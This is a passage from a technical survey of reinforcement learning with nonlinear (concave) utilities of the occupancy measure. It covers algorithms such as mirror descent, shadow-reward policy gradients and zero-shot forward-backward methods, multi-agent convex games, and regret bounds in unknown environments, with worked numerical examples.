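Geist and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a small gridworld of four connected rooms. The agent started in the top left corner and knew the transitions, and all computations were exact. Fictitious play ran for 300 iterations, and online mirror descent used about the same number of policy evaluations. Policy evaluations are a fair basis for comparison because fictitious play needs several of them to find each best response.

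| Goal | Utility | Result for online mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| Even exploration | state entropy | final entropy almost the same, exploitability much lower |
| Matching a target | −KL(d ‖ q), with q in separate patches | faster on both measures |
| Safety | return minus a squared penalty on cost | faster on both, with a much clearer lead in exploitability |
| Three rewards at once | −Σₖ (1 − ⟨rₖ, d⟩)² | clearly ahead on both |

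Online mirror descent was also faster on both measures during the entropy run. The near-tie in final entropy is consistent with the square root in the bound, since policies with almost equal utilities can still differ noticeably in exploitability. In the matching task, no agent could match the target exactly because it had to cross the gaps between patches. The best achievable divergence was therefore unknown, but exploitability would still be zero at the optimum. These results make online mirror descent a promising replacement for Frank-Wolfe in small, known environments, but the experiments did not cover cases where the agent has to estimate its occupancy measure from samples.

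### Inferring a nonlinear goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. The usual test is that no action would have done better under that reward than the agent's own policy. If an entropy maximiser goes left half the time in the two-branch example, only fixed rewards that make both branches equally good, such as zero everywhere, pass this test. These rewards don't explain why the agent splits its visits evenly.

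*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) shows that the usual test can exclude the true reward. In its example, a ship's captain can sail past sharks (reward −100) to port A (10), port B (5) or port C (1). A captain with unlimited attention would take the narrow route to A. The captain in the example finds it hard to depart from low-effort habits, which adds a KL penalty to the utility, and so sails a safer, less precise course to B. That course is not optimal under the true rewards, so standard methods reject those rewards however much data they have.

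Since an optimal policy is an equilibrium, Çelikok and colleagues look instead for a population-dependent reward R under which the observed occupancy measure d_E has zero exploitability. Inferring rewards from equilibrium behaviour is known as inverse game theory. The search is itself a game,

min over R of max over d of ⟨d − d_E, R(·, d_E)⟩,

in which one side proposes rewards and the other looks for a profitable deviation. If exploitability is convex in the parameters of R, and R is smooth, an existing algorithm finds a reward with exploitability at most ε in about 1/ε² iterations.

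The test is correct but weak because it involves R only at d_E. It does not constrain how the reward changes when behaviour changes, and a reward that is zero everywhere still passes. Anything an observer learns about the goal beyond d_E must come from the family of rewards they choose to search. The paper assumes known transitions, reports no experiments, and leaves open how much data would be enough.

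### Several agents with different nonlinear goals

In a mean-field game, the agents are identical and individually negligible. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt et al., 2025) drops both assumptions. A finite number of players share an environment, and each player has its own utility, which is concave in that player's occupancy measure. The transitions depend on everyone's actions, so the occupancy measures available to one player depend on the policies of the others.

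Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in which each player uses a single, possibly stochastic, policy. The standard proof for games with ordinary rewards requires each player's set of best responses to be convex. Here the set is convex in occupancy measures but not in policies, for the same reason that entropy is not concave in the policy. Gemp and colleagues therefore use a more general theorem, which only requires that the set can shrink continuously to a point.

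Finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as in ordinary Markov games, for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Gemp and colleagues use gradient descent to minimise an upper bound on exploitability, but this isn't guaranteed to succeed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they started with a penalty for departing from recorded human play and gradually removed it. The resulting policy stayed close to the human one and earned 0.48 per player, slightly more than the human policy's 0.46. Its exploitability was 0.00014, compared with 0.47 for the human policy. In a simulated warehouse, a penalty on moving fast too often in a shared pickup area cut the share of fast moves there from 69% to 42%.

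*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) also lets a player's utility depend on the other players' occupancy measures, as when a team of robots should cover an area together. If the utilities are jointly concave in all these measures and every state is visited, the equilibria are exactly the points where no player can improve to first order. When a single potential describes all the players' incentives, the players can learn an ε-approximate equilibrium if each follows its own policy gradient. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples with a simulator that can start anywhere, and 1/ε⁵ from ordinary runs.

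Plain gradient steps can cycle when players have opposed interests, as in the game against a reward player. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a small quadratic penalty on one player's occupancy measure, and proves convergence in a polynomial number of steps.

An equilibrium among several players with a common goal need not maximize their shared payoff. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if they meet at one door, 1 if they meet at another, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at the worse door is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

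## How can policy gradients optimise a goal with no value function?

Frank-Wolfe and fictitious play compute a best response to each new reward, which can take a lot of computation. A policy-gradient method instead moves the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, a short distance in the direction that raises the objective fastest. A general utility has no value function, but it has a gradient with respect to θ, which standard algorithms can estimate once they have the right reward.

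### An ordinary gradient with a frozen reward

Let d_θ be the occupancy measure of the policy with parameters θ. By the chain rule,

∇_θ F(d_θ) = Σₛ,ₐ [∂F/∂d(s,a)] · ∇_θ d_θ(s,a).

For a fixed reward r, the return is ⟨r, d_θ⟩ and its gradient is Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · ∇_θ d_θ(s,a). This equals the gradient of F(d_θ) when r(s,a) = ∂F/∂d(s,a), which is called the shadow reward. The agent can therefore compute the shadow reward for its current policy, hold it fixed for one ordinary policy-gradient step, and then recompute it. Because the reward is fixed during each step, it has a well-defined value function.

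The usual estimator, REINFORCE, averages the following quantity over runs:

(1 − γ) Σₜ ∇_θ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · Σ_{h ≥ t} γʰ r(s_h, a_h).

It makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it.

In the two-branch example, state entropy has a slope of about −1.25 in p at p = 0.8. The shadow reward there is 1.30 at the start, −0.672 on the left and 0.715 on the right. With these rewards held fixed, the slope of the return in p is 0.9 × (−0.672 − 0.715) ≈ −1.25, which matches the slope of the entropy. Sampled runs give the same slope on average. A run to the left has a return of −0.474, and the slope of ln p is 1.25. A run to the right has a return of 0.774, and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −5. The average over runs is therefore 0.8 × 1.25 × (−0.474) + 0.2 × (−5) × 0.774 ≈ −1.25.

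### Estimating the shadow reward

In this calculation the agent knew its own occupancy measure. Normally it has to estimate the measure, and errors in the estimate carry over into the reward. Suppose the agent counts visits over ten runs at p = 0.8. If nine runs go left, the estimated slope is −1.98, and if seven do, it is −0.76. About one time in nine, all ten go left, and the reward on the right is infinite.

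Some utilities need much less information. Zhang and colleagues consider a safety limit C with a logarithmic barrier, F(d) = ⟨r, d⟩ + β ln(C − ⟨c, d⟩). The shadow reward is r − βc/(C − ⟨c, d⟩), so the agent only has to estimate one number, its expected cost. If the goal is to explore every direction in feature space, the reward is the squared component of the feature vector along the least explored direction. Entropy and KL divergence are harder because the reward in each state depends on how often the agent visits that state.

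For concave utilities, Zhang and colleagues found a way to compute the gradient without first estimating d_θ. They use the identity behind the game against a reward player, F(d) = min_z [⟨z, d⟩ + c(z)], where c is the Fenchel conjugate up to sign. Let V(z) = ⟨z, d_θ⟩ be the current policy's return under a trial reward z. Their variational policy gradient theorem states that

∇_θ F(d_θ) = lim_{δ→0} argmax_x min_z { V(z) + δ⟨∇_θ V(z), x⟩ + c(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖² }.

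The vector x is a candidate direction for changing θ. To first order, moving θ by δx changes the occupancy measure to d_θ + δ(∇_θ d_θ)x, and the first two terms are the return of this new measure under z. Minimising over z therefore gives the new measure's utility, which is approximately F(d_θ) + δ⟨g, x⟩, where g is the gradient we want. After subtracting the penalty, the part that depends on x is δ(⟨g, x⟩ − ‖x‖²/2), which is largest at x = g.

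Only V(z) and its gradient depend on the environment, and the agent can estimate both by averaging over episodes. The algorithm alternates between updating z and x. For entropy, each visit to a state-action pair lowers its trial reward, while the term c(z) pushes rewards back up. The updates to x move it towards the policy gradient for the current z. With n episodes the error is of order 1/√n, plus a small term from cutting episodes short. However, the bound assumes that F is smooth, so entropy has to be modified to satisfy it, and z still has one entry for every state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a gridworld with 16 states. The estimated gradients came to point in almost exactly the same direction as gradients computed by brute force, and the trained policy covered the lake much better than random actions did.

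### Hidden concavity

Zhang and colleagues prove that small steps do not get stuck, even though the entropy in the six-state environment is not concave in the policy, provided that policies and occupancy measures correspond closely enough. Under that condition, the problem is concave after a change of variables, which need not be carried out. Optimisation researchers call this hidden convexity, or hidden concavity when the aim is to maximise.

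Suppose that each achievable occupancy measure comes from exactly one θ, that these measures form a convex set, and that changing the occupancy measure by some distance never requires changing θ by more than ℓ times that distance. Let G be the current shortfall from the optimum d\*, and let D be the largest distance between two occupancy measures. Now consider the blend

d_η = (1 − η) d_θ + η d\*.

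Because F is concave, this blend improves the utility by at least ηG. The parameters that produce it are at most ηℓD away from θ. The utility therefore rises at a rate of at least G/(ℓD) in some direction, so G must be zero if no direction gives a first-order improvement.

The same comparison gives a rate. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient step with step size 1/L does at least as well as moving to the blend, up to an error of L(ηℓD)². Hence

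G_{k+1} ≤ (1 − η) G_k + Lℓ²D²η².

This is the one-step inequality of the Frank-Wolfe method with a different constant, but η appears only in the proof, and the algorithm keeps a single policy instead of a mixture. Zhang and colleagues obtain G_k ≤ 4Lℓ²D²/(k + 1). The shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per step if F is also strongly concave, like the negative squared distance from an expert, so a nonlinear goal can in this respect be easier to optimise than an ordinary reward.

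Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. As in the mean-field game, the shortfall is at most the exploitability. That is a best response's gain under one frozen reward, so existing theory for ordinary rewards applies. It bounds the gain by the steepest available slope times a coefficient,

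κ = (1/(1 − γ)) · maxₛ d_br(s)/μ(s),

where d_br is the state occupancy of the best response and μ is a distribution that gives every state positive probability. The advantage of this proof is that it can borrow from the large literature on standard policy gradients, including work on other ways of parameterising a policy.

### Where the argument fails

Both proofs need the agent to have some chance of starting in, or otherwise sampling, every state. Without this, learning can go wrong, as in the following example from the six-state environment in the limit γ → 1. Suppose the agent always goes left at the start, splits evenly between A and B, and would always go to B if it reached the right middle state. Its visits to A, B and C are (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the utility is minus the squared distance from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), this policy scores −1/6, while the best possible score is 0.

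The shadow reward is 2/3 at C and −1/3 at A and B. But going right more often only leads to B, where the reward is no higher than on the left branch. Changing the choice in the right middle state has no effect, since no run gets there. Every component of the gradient is therefore zero. The agent has to change both choices together to benefit. A best response to the same reward would go right and then to C, so the Frank-Wolfe method would escape immediately.

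Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every state to have a positive starting probability. For policies stored as tables, their bound includes the square of a ratio: the share of time the optimal policy spends in a state divided by the probability of starting there, taken at the state where it is largest. If the optimal policy spends half its time in a state where only one run in a thousand starts, the ratio for that state is 500 and its square is 250,000.

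A restricted policy class can make the argument fail even if the agent visits every state. Suppose the agent can't tell the two middle states apart, so its chance of choosing A from the left state must equal its chance of choosing B from the right state. It can always end in A or always end in C, but no stationary policy ends half its runs in A and half in C, so the blend d_η may not exist. If an ordinary reward gives 1 on A, 0.9 on C and 0 on B, "always C" is a local maximum because any small change to either choice sends some runs to B, yet "always A" earns more. Policies represented by neural networks generally have restrictions of this kind, though they are harder to see.

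One-to-one correspondence is not enough either. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and 2π. Substituting u = cos(x/2) turns the function into 2u² − 1, which is convex, and each x has its own u. But x = 0 is a stationary point where cos x is at its maximum. This happens because u hardly changes near x = 0, so no finite ℓ exists.

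The common softmax parameterisation, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for two actions, has this problem near deterministic policies. At p = 0.999 in the two-branch example, state entropy is 0.62 nats below its maximum, but its slope in θ is only −0.006. Zhang and colleagues' assumptions hold for softmax only if θ stays within a bounded region. Even then, the constants can be bad enough to allow very slow convergence. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a hidden-convex function on which any descent method started from a certain point needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension to reduce the function's value by 75%.

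### Distance on the occupancy polytope

The shadow reward is accurate only near the current occupancy measure, so a good algorithm should limit how far that measure moves in one step. Equal changes in θ can have very different effects on it, as the softmax example shows. In the geometric picture of Milosevic and Scherf, an update solves

d_{k+1} = argmax_d ⟨∇F(d_k), d − d_k⟩ − (1/η) · Div(d ‖ d_k),

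where Div is a measure of how far d is from d_k. Without this penalty, the solution would be a best response at a corner of the polytope. With it, the policy moves part of the way and can remain stochastic.

Milosevic and Scherf argue that PPO and TRPO, two widely used actor-critic algorithms, already perform approximate mirror descent because they penalise changes in action probabilities in the states the agent visits. These algorithms can optimise a nonlinear goal if the shadow reward replaces the usual reward. Milosevic and Scherf also propose a Hessian policy gradient, which measures distance between policies using the curvature of a convex function on the polytope of occupancy measures. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, they sought two policies that visit different states but whose combined state visits stay within 0.1 bits of an initial policy's. Their method came close to the optimum, and they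 report that it compared favourably with a standard Lagrangian policy gradient. One small gridworld illustrates the method more than it tests it, but the reason for measuring distance this way is convincing.

### Noise, teams and large state spaces

The original convergence proof assumed exact gradients. A 2021 follow-up by Junyu Zhang, Mengdi Wang and others used the chain rule directly and reduced the noise in the gradient estimates. It carries over the previous estimate and corrects it by the difference between the new and old policies' gradients on the same runs. Those runs come from only one of the two policies, so the correction needs importance weights, which can become very large. The method limits the size of each step to control these weights. According to Fatkhullin and colleagues, it still required large batches of runs, which a 2023 method by Anas Barakat, Ilyas Fatkhullin and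 Niao He avoided by normalising the step length.

Fatkhullin and colleagues show that simpler methods also work. Using one noisy gradient per step, these methods reach an error of ε in about 1/ε³ steps, or 1/ε if the hidden problem is strongly convex. The analysis assumes that the noise averages out to zero. An agent that plugs estimated visit counts into a curved utility does not quite satisfy this assumption, because errors in the shadow reward need not average out.

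The decentralised shadow-reward actor-critic, a 2022 algorithm by Junyu Zhang, Amrit Singh Bedi and colleagues, applies the idea to teams of agents. Each agent estimates its own occupancy measure, derives a shadow reward from it, and trains an ordinary critic on that reward, while exchanging information with its neighbours.

For large state spaces, Barakat and colleagues replace the table of counts with a parametric distribution over states, such as a neural network with m parameters. They choose the parameters that make the visited states most likely, multiply the fitted distribution by the policy's action probabilities, and compute the shadow reward only for the state-action pairs that appear in the sampled runs. Estimating the occupancy measure to within an error of ε takes about m/ε² samples, regardless of the number of states. This estimate cannot be trained the way a value function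 is, because an occupancy depends on all the states that could have come before, while a value depends on the states that come next, which can be observed in a run.

The 2023 paper proposed a least-squares fit instead, with errors weighted by the starting distribution. If a robot always starts in the same place, the fit measures the estimate's error only there. Maximum likelihood uses the states the agent visits.

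With this estimator, about m/ε² samples bring the squared gradient below ε for any smooth utility, and about m/ε⁴ bring a concave utility within ε of its maximum. The second result assumes that the parametric family contains the true occupancy measures and that policies correspond locally to occupancy measures. Tabular policies satisfy the second assumption, but they need an entry for every state-action pair. The number of samples might not depend on the number of states, but the global guarantee covers a compact neural-network policy only if both assumptions hold.

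*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes experiments on learning from demonstrations. Counting did reasonably well in a gridworld with 100 states, but the fitted distribution did far better with 1,000 and 10,000 states. In a StarCraft task with three units against four, counting was infeasible.

### When the utility itself is uncertain

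All these methods assume that the designer has written down the right F. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider a set Ξ of possible utilities and solve

max_θ min_{ξ ∈ Ξ} F_ξ(d_θ).

The set of utilities might contain every F_ξ whose parameters ξ lie within some distance of an estimate. Uncertain rewards and constrained problems are special cases. The basic algorithm takes several gradient steps on ξ to find the worst utility for the current policy, then one policy-gradient step using that utility's shadow reward. If F_ξ is concave in d and strongly convex in ξ, the squared gradient of the worst-case objective falls as 1/√K over K rounds, provided the sampling and inner-loop errors vanish.

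Strong convexity in ξ matters because it makes the worst case unique. Suppose that in the two-branch example an expert goes left with an unknown probability ξ between 0.6 and 0.8, and the utility is −1.62(p − ξ)². The robust choice is p = 0.7. When p is slightly higher, the worst case is ξ = 0.6 and the reward pushes the agent right, but when p is slightly lower, the worst case is ξ = 0.8 and the reward pushes the agent left. Gradient steps can therefore keep jumping back and forth across 0.7.

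For such problems, Liu and colleagues add quadratic penalties that keep θ and ξ near their previous values, and compute each step from gradients at a look-ahead point. The squared gradients then fall as (log K)/K under the Minty condition, which requires that the joint updates never point away from some particular solution. The expert example violates that condition, and zero gradients there do not guarantee that ξ is the worst-case utility. At p = ξ = 0.65 both gradients are zero, but ξ is the most favourable utility for the agent.

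Liu and colleagues ran the basic algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, to make it more helpful within a safety limit. The objective stabilised during training. On a small exploration problem, the second algorithm's objective and gradients also stabilised. These experiments test convergence, but not whether a robust policy does better once the utility changes. The language-model objective was also linear in both d and ξ, so it did not test a nonlinear utility.

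### Optimising a new utility without further training

Policy gradient methods normally train from scratch for every new goal. Zero-shot methods do the compute-heavy training once, on data without rewards, and then produce a policy for each goal with little extra computation. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends one such method to nonlinear goals.

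The original forward-backward method learns a family of policies, each with an index vector z. It approximates the occupancy measure of each policy by a product of two sets of learned features, one describing where an action leads under that policy and the other describing the states reached. The second set also converts any reward into an index z, and the policy with that index is optimal for the reward if the approximation is exact. But these policies choose the action with the highest value, so they can all be deterministic, and the family may then contain no good policy for exploring the states evenly.

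The soft version adds a bonus for random action choices, which makes every policy π that gives all actions positive probability optimal for some fixed reward, such as ln π(a | s). With that reward, the return plus the bonus for any policy π′ is minus the average KL divergence of π′ from π in the states π′ visits. This is at most zero, and π achieves zero. In the two-branch example, rewards of ln 0.7 for choosing left and ln 0.3 for choosing right make p = 0.7 optimal. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to optimal for any differentiable utility, concave or not.

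The theorem does not identify the right index, so the method searches for it. After rescaling, all the indices lie inside a ball, with the uniformly random policy at the centre and deterministic policies at the surface. In the experiments, Bagatella and colleagues drew 1,024 indices, estimated each policy's occupancy measure offline, computed F and kept the best policy. They estimated occupancies either from the learned features or with a separate generative model called a flow model.

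Their first environment resembles the two-branch example with a continuum of branches. The agent chooses a point in a plane and stays there. Scores are averages over three training runs:

| Goal | Original, features | Soft, features | Original, flow model | Soft, flow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic expert | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
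| Imitating a stochastic expert | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Even exploration | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Safety constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robustness | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Stochastic policies help most where the goal requires randomness, but only if the agent can estimate their occupancy measures well. For exploration, the soft family scores 0.49 with one estimator and 0.90 with the other. The result for the safety constraint is very uncertain (±0.52).

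In tests on four simulated control tasks, the soft method with the flow model raised state entropy from 12.6 to 14.0 for a walking robot and from 11.7 to 13.6 for a running one, but in a maze the difference was within the margin of error. State-action entropy rose much more, from 10–12 to 15–19, partly because random actions directly increase that measure. On ordinary rewards, the soft method matched the original when the bonus was small.

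Covering every stochastic policy exactly would require infinitely many features, so a real system learns a narrower family of policies. Random search also becomes less reliable as the index gets longer. But unlike a policy gradient, the search can't get stuck at a bad stationary point, and it returns a single policy rather than the mixture that Frank-Wolfe returns.

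## How fast can an agent learn such a goal in an unknown environment?

Most of the methods so far are evaluated only on the final policy, no matter how badly the agent behaves during training. When behavior during learning also counts, the usual measure is regret, the agent's cumulative shortfall relative to the best it could have done with full knowledge of the environment.

At each step, let the agent's action yield K outcomes between 0 and 1, such as the amount of help each of K groups receives. After T steps the agent has a vector of averages, w, and its score is g(w) for some concave g. An occupancy utility is the special case with one outcome per state-action pair, equal to 1 when the agent is there. With v(s,a) for the mean outcomes, the benchmark is the maximum of g(Σ d(s,a) v(s,a)) over the polytope of long-run average occupancies, and the regret is

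Reg(T) = benchmark − g(w).

Because w is an average, a successful learner's regret shrinks to zero.

### Two towns and a road

Cheung (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives*, studies a small environment that one can picture as a mobile clinic serving two towns. Each step in a town treats one patient there. Driving to the other town takes two steps, through a junction, and treats nobody. The goal is to spend half of all steps treating patients in each town:

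g(w) = −½ [(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²].

A stationary deterministic policy always turns the same way at the junction, so in the long run it serves at most one town. The best such policy scores −0.25. If the clinic instead alternates between serving the first town and serving the second, with n patients per stay, each town gets a share of ½ − 1/(n + 2), and the score is −1/(n + 2)². Switching after every patient scores −0.111, because the clinic spends two thirds of its time on the road. Stays of 10 patients score −0.007, and stays of 100 score about −0.0001.

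Randomising does not remove the loss. A clinic that leaves town with probability 1% at each step, and picks a direction at random at the junction, gives each town a share of about 0.49 however long it runs. Cheung proves that no stationary policy reaches the optimum here, as in the earlier example of splitting time evenly between two rooms. Very long stays do not solve the problem either, since halfway through a round of 100-patient stays the clinic has served only one town, so the stays have to lengthen over time.

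### Deciding when to switch

Cheung's algorithm, TFW-UCRL2, pursues such a goal without being given the transitions or the mean outcomes. Like UCRL2, it plans with the most favourable values that fit its data, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. Its reward uses the Frank-Wolfe gradient ∇g(w), evaluated at the average outcomes so far. In the clinic example, the reward for a patient in a town is ½ minus that town's current share, so it is higher for the neglected town.

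These two ingredients alone are not enough. Suppose the agent updates its reward at every step. As soon as one town is ahead, the best response is to drive to the other and stay there for good. The planner maximises the long-run average, so it correctly ignores the time lost to a one-time drive. But after one patient, the other town is ahead and the agent drives back. It keeps switching after every patient, and its regret stays at 0.111.

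UCRL2's own schedule, by contrast, replans too rarely, only when the agent has doubled its visits to some state-action pair. In the clinic, each stay would double the number of patients treated in that town, so the treatments would keep swinging between an even split and two to one. At two to one, the regret is about 0.028, no matter how much time has passed.

The gradient threshold rule falls between these extremes. At each step of a plan, the agent measures how far the current gradient has drifted from the one it planned with and adds this to a running total. It plans again when the total exceeds a threshold Q or a visit count doubles. At step t, one more outcome changes the averages by about 1/t. After n steps of a plan, the drift is therefore proportional to n/t and the total to n²/t, which reaches Q when n is of order √(Qt). With Q = 0.35, a stay in the clinic lasts about √t steps. By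 step 10,000 the agent has made about 200 trips and spent 4% of its time driving. By step 1,000,000 it has made about 2,000 trips and spent 0.4% of its time driving.

The reward in this problem depends on a long-run average, so it drifts slowly and can't jump at every step the way the reward did in the earlier two-room counterexample to Zahavy and colleagues' regret bound.

### The regret bound

Cheung's companion paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019), covers any concave g that is smooth. With distances between outcome vectors measured in the ordinary way, and leaving out logarithms and faster-vanishing terms, the regret is with high probability at most of order

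√β · (√Q + ℓD/√Q) · K^(3/4) / √T + ℓ√K · D√(ΓSA) / √T.

Here ℓ is the steepest slope of g, and β is how fast its gradient can change. K is the number of outcomes, and √K is the length of the largest possible outcome vector. As before, D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, and S is the number of states. A is the average number of actions per state, and Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The √Q term comes from acting on an out-of-date gradient, and the 1/√Q term comes from switching, which requires travel and interrupts learning. Setting Q = ℓ balances how the two terms depend on ℓ. The second half of the bound comes from having to learn the environment.

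The theorem assumes that the agent knows g and can reach every state from every other state. The two-branch example violates the second assumption.

If g is linear, β is zero and the first half of the bound disappears. The rest matches UCRL2's bound for ordinary rewards, DS√(A/T), when Γ is replaced by its largest possible value, S. A smooth nonlinear goal therefore increases the constants in the bound but does not change its dependence on T. The constants are still mild if g penalises the average squared shortfall from K targets, because the bound then does not depend on K.

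Utilities with kinks are harder. One fairness goal is to maximise the total of the κ smallest outcomes, which for κ = 1 is the familiar minimum. Its gradient jumps when two groups change places, so Cheung uses mirror descent and obtains

κD/T^(1/3) + κD√(ΓSA/T).

State entropy also gets a T^(−1/3) rate after smoothing.

It is unclear whether kinks make learning this slow. Cheung's lower bound uses an environment like the clinic and a utility that penalizes absolute deviations from an even split. If the agent makes T^α trips in T steps, travel takes up a share of order T^(α−1) of its time. If it makes fewer, some stay is long enough to unbalance the averages by order T^(−α). At α = ½ both losses are of order 1/√T, and even an agent that knows the environment cannot avoid them at all times. That leaves a gap between the lower bound of 1/√T and T^(−1/3). With squared deviations, the same imbalance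 lowers the utility by only order 1/T, so in the clinic the algorithm does better than its general guarantee.

In simulations of state coverage, the regret after 100,000 steps was low for a wide middle range of Q and higher at both extremes. In one environment, a hub with 12 branches, the agent's goal was to avoid the hub and visit the branches equally often. It could not reach that target, but all 13 visit frequencies converged to the best achievable ones.

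### Learning in episodes

If the environment resets after every L steps, the agent can change policy at each reset without using steps to travel between states. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies fairness among several agents in this setting. Its algorithm keeps a confidence region for the unknown environment and uses online convex optimisation to choose a policy within it. The average regret approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. Because searching over all plausible environments takes a lot of computation, the paper also offers a policy-gradient method that needs less.

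Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, avoid the search by planning in a single estimated environment. Their utility is a sum of concave functions, one for the occupancy at each step of the episode. Mirror descent on such a problem normally ends each update with an expensive projection back onto the polytope. They remove the projection by choosing a suitable distance between policies, the KL divergence between the whole runs that the two policies produce. The update then has a closed form,

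π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(τ Q(s,a)),

where τ is the step size and Q(s,a) is now an action value. The agent computes it backwards from the end of the episode, using the shadow reward minus a penalty for changing the policy at later steps. In a known environment, the best of the first k policies is within order 1/√k of the optimum. Perolat and colleagues' similar update for mean-field games had a proof only for infinitely small steps.

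The online version, Greedy MD-CURL, handles a utility that can change arbitrarily between episodes and that the agent sees only after each episode. Over T episodes, its total regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight is of order √T log T. But the agent must already know how its state responds to its actions and to random noise, and only the distribution of the noise is unknown. For example, a manager of electric-car charging might know how batteries charge but not when drivers come and go. Because the agent knows how noise affects each state, every observed noise value improves its model of all of them. It therefore never has to explore, and the regret bound depends on the number of states only through a logarithm.

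When the dynamics are fully unknown, the same algorithm's guarantee has an additional factor of (1/ξ)^L, where ξ is the smallest probability the agent ever gives to an action and L is the episode length. For ξ = 0.1 and the 40-step episodes used in the experiments, that factor is 10⁴⁰.

### Why the agent needs a bonus

Moreno and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to one term in the regret. Errors in the estimated transitions do little lasting harm in states the agent visits often, since it keeps collecting data there. But regret compares the agent with another policy, which may rely on states the agent hardly visits. The estimates for those states can stay wrong indefinitely, and the agent may never discover that the other policy is better.

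Their algorithm, Bonus O-MD-CURL, therefore adds to the shadow reward at step n a bonus of

ℓ (L − n) · √(2S ln(SALT/δ)) / √(max(1, number of visits)),

where ℓ bounds the slope of each step's utility and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bonus is large enough to cover the harm that a wrong estimate at that state-action pair could do over the rest of the episode. In the proof, the bonus that the rival policy would collect cancels the troublesome term. The bonus that the agent itself collects remains, but it shrinks as visits accumulate. The average regret per episode is of order

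ℓ L³ S^(3/2) √(A/T),

which was the first near-optimal bound for changing concave utilities in a wholly unknown environment. The dependence on A and T is the best possible. Compared with the best bound for linear rewards, there is an extra factor of L√S.

In a gridworld of four rooms, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding certain cells. Greedy MD-CURL had not reached the target after 1,000 episodes, while the version with the bonus reached it and avoided those cells.

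In a harder variant, the agent sees only its score after each episode, not the function that produced it, so it has to estimate the gradient by trial. It plays an occupancy measure shifted slightly in a random direction and multiplies the resulting score by that direction. On average, the product points in a direction that increases the score. The method needs room to shift in every direction within the polytope. Moreno and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every action can lead to every state with at least some minimum probability, which rules out any deterministic environment. If the agent knows the transitions, it can fit the shape of its trial shifts to the polytope and drop that assumption. Either way, the total regret grows as T^(3/4). More elaborate methods for general convex problems achieve √T, but nobody had adapted them to this setting.

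### When there are too many states to count

All these bounds grow with the number of states. The 1/ε² result of Lin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids this by assuming that the transitions have the form

P(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where the agent knows the feature vectors φ and ψ and has to learn only the matrix M. With a million states and four actions, a full transition table has 4 trillion entries. With 20 features on each side, M has 400.

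The same structure gives the occupancy measure. Averaging the formula over the agent's visits at the current step gives the chance of being in s′ at the next step, which is (average of φ)ᵀ M ψ(s′). The agent therefore needs only an average feature vector for each step of the episode, and can compute the occupancy of any state when it needs the shadow reward there. This works for utilities such as smoothed entropy, where the shadow reward at a state-action pair depends only on that pair's occupancy. As in the tabular case, a bonus encourages the agent to visit poorly known regions.

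Their first algorithm estimates the average features from fresh runs of each new policy and needs about 1/ε⁴ runs in total. The second collects one run per policy and reuses all the old ones. Because the old runs came from other policies, averaging their features would give the wrong occupancy. A regression corrects for this and reduces the total to about 1/ε², though an error remains that depends on how well the policy class can represent the updates. Lin and colleagues extend this to linear Markov decision processes, in which the agent knows φ but not ψ. The estimated model stores entries only for states that have appeared as a next state in the data.

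### The bias of plug-in gradients

Policy-gradient methods have a different statistical problem. Suppose the utility is g(J₁, …, J_K), a concave function of several expected returns. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of the returns, each weighted by the slope of g with respect to that return. The agent doesn't know the true returns, so it computes the slopes from returns estimated over a batch of runs. These slopes are usually biased, even if the estimated returns are unbiased.

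For example, let g contain ln J, a common choice for fairness, and let each run return 1 or 3 with equal probability. The expected return J is 2, so the correct slope is 0.5. Estimating J from one run gives a slope of 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.667. With two runs the average slope is 0.583, and with four it is 0.538. Averaging more estimates at the same batch size doesn't reduce this bias.

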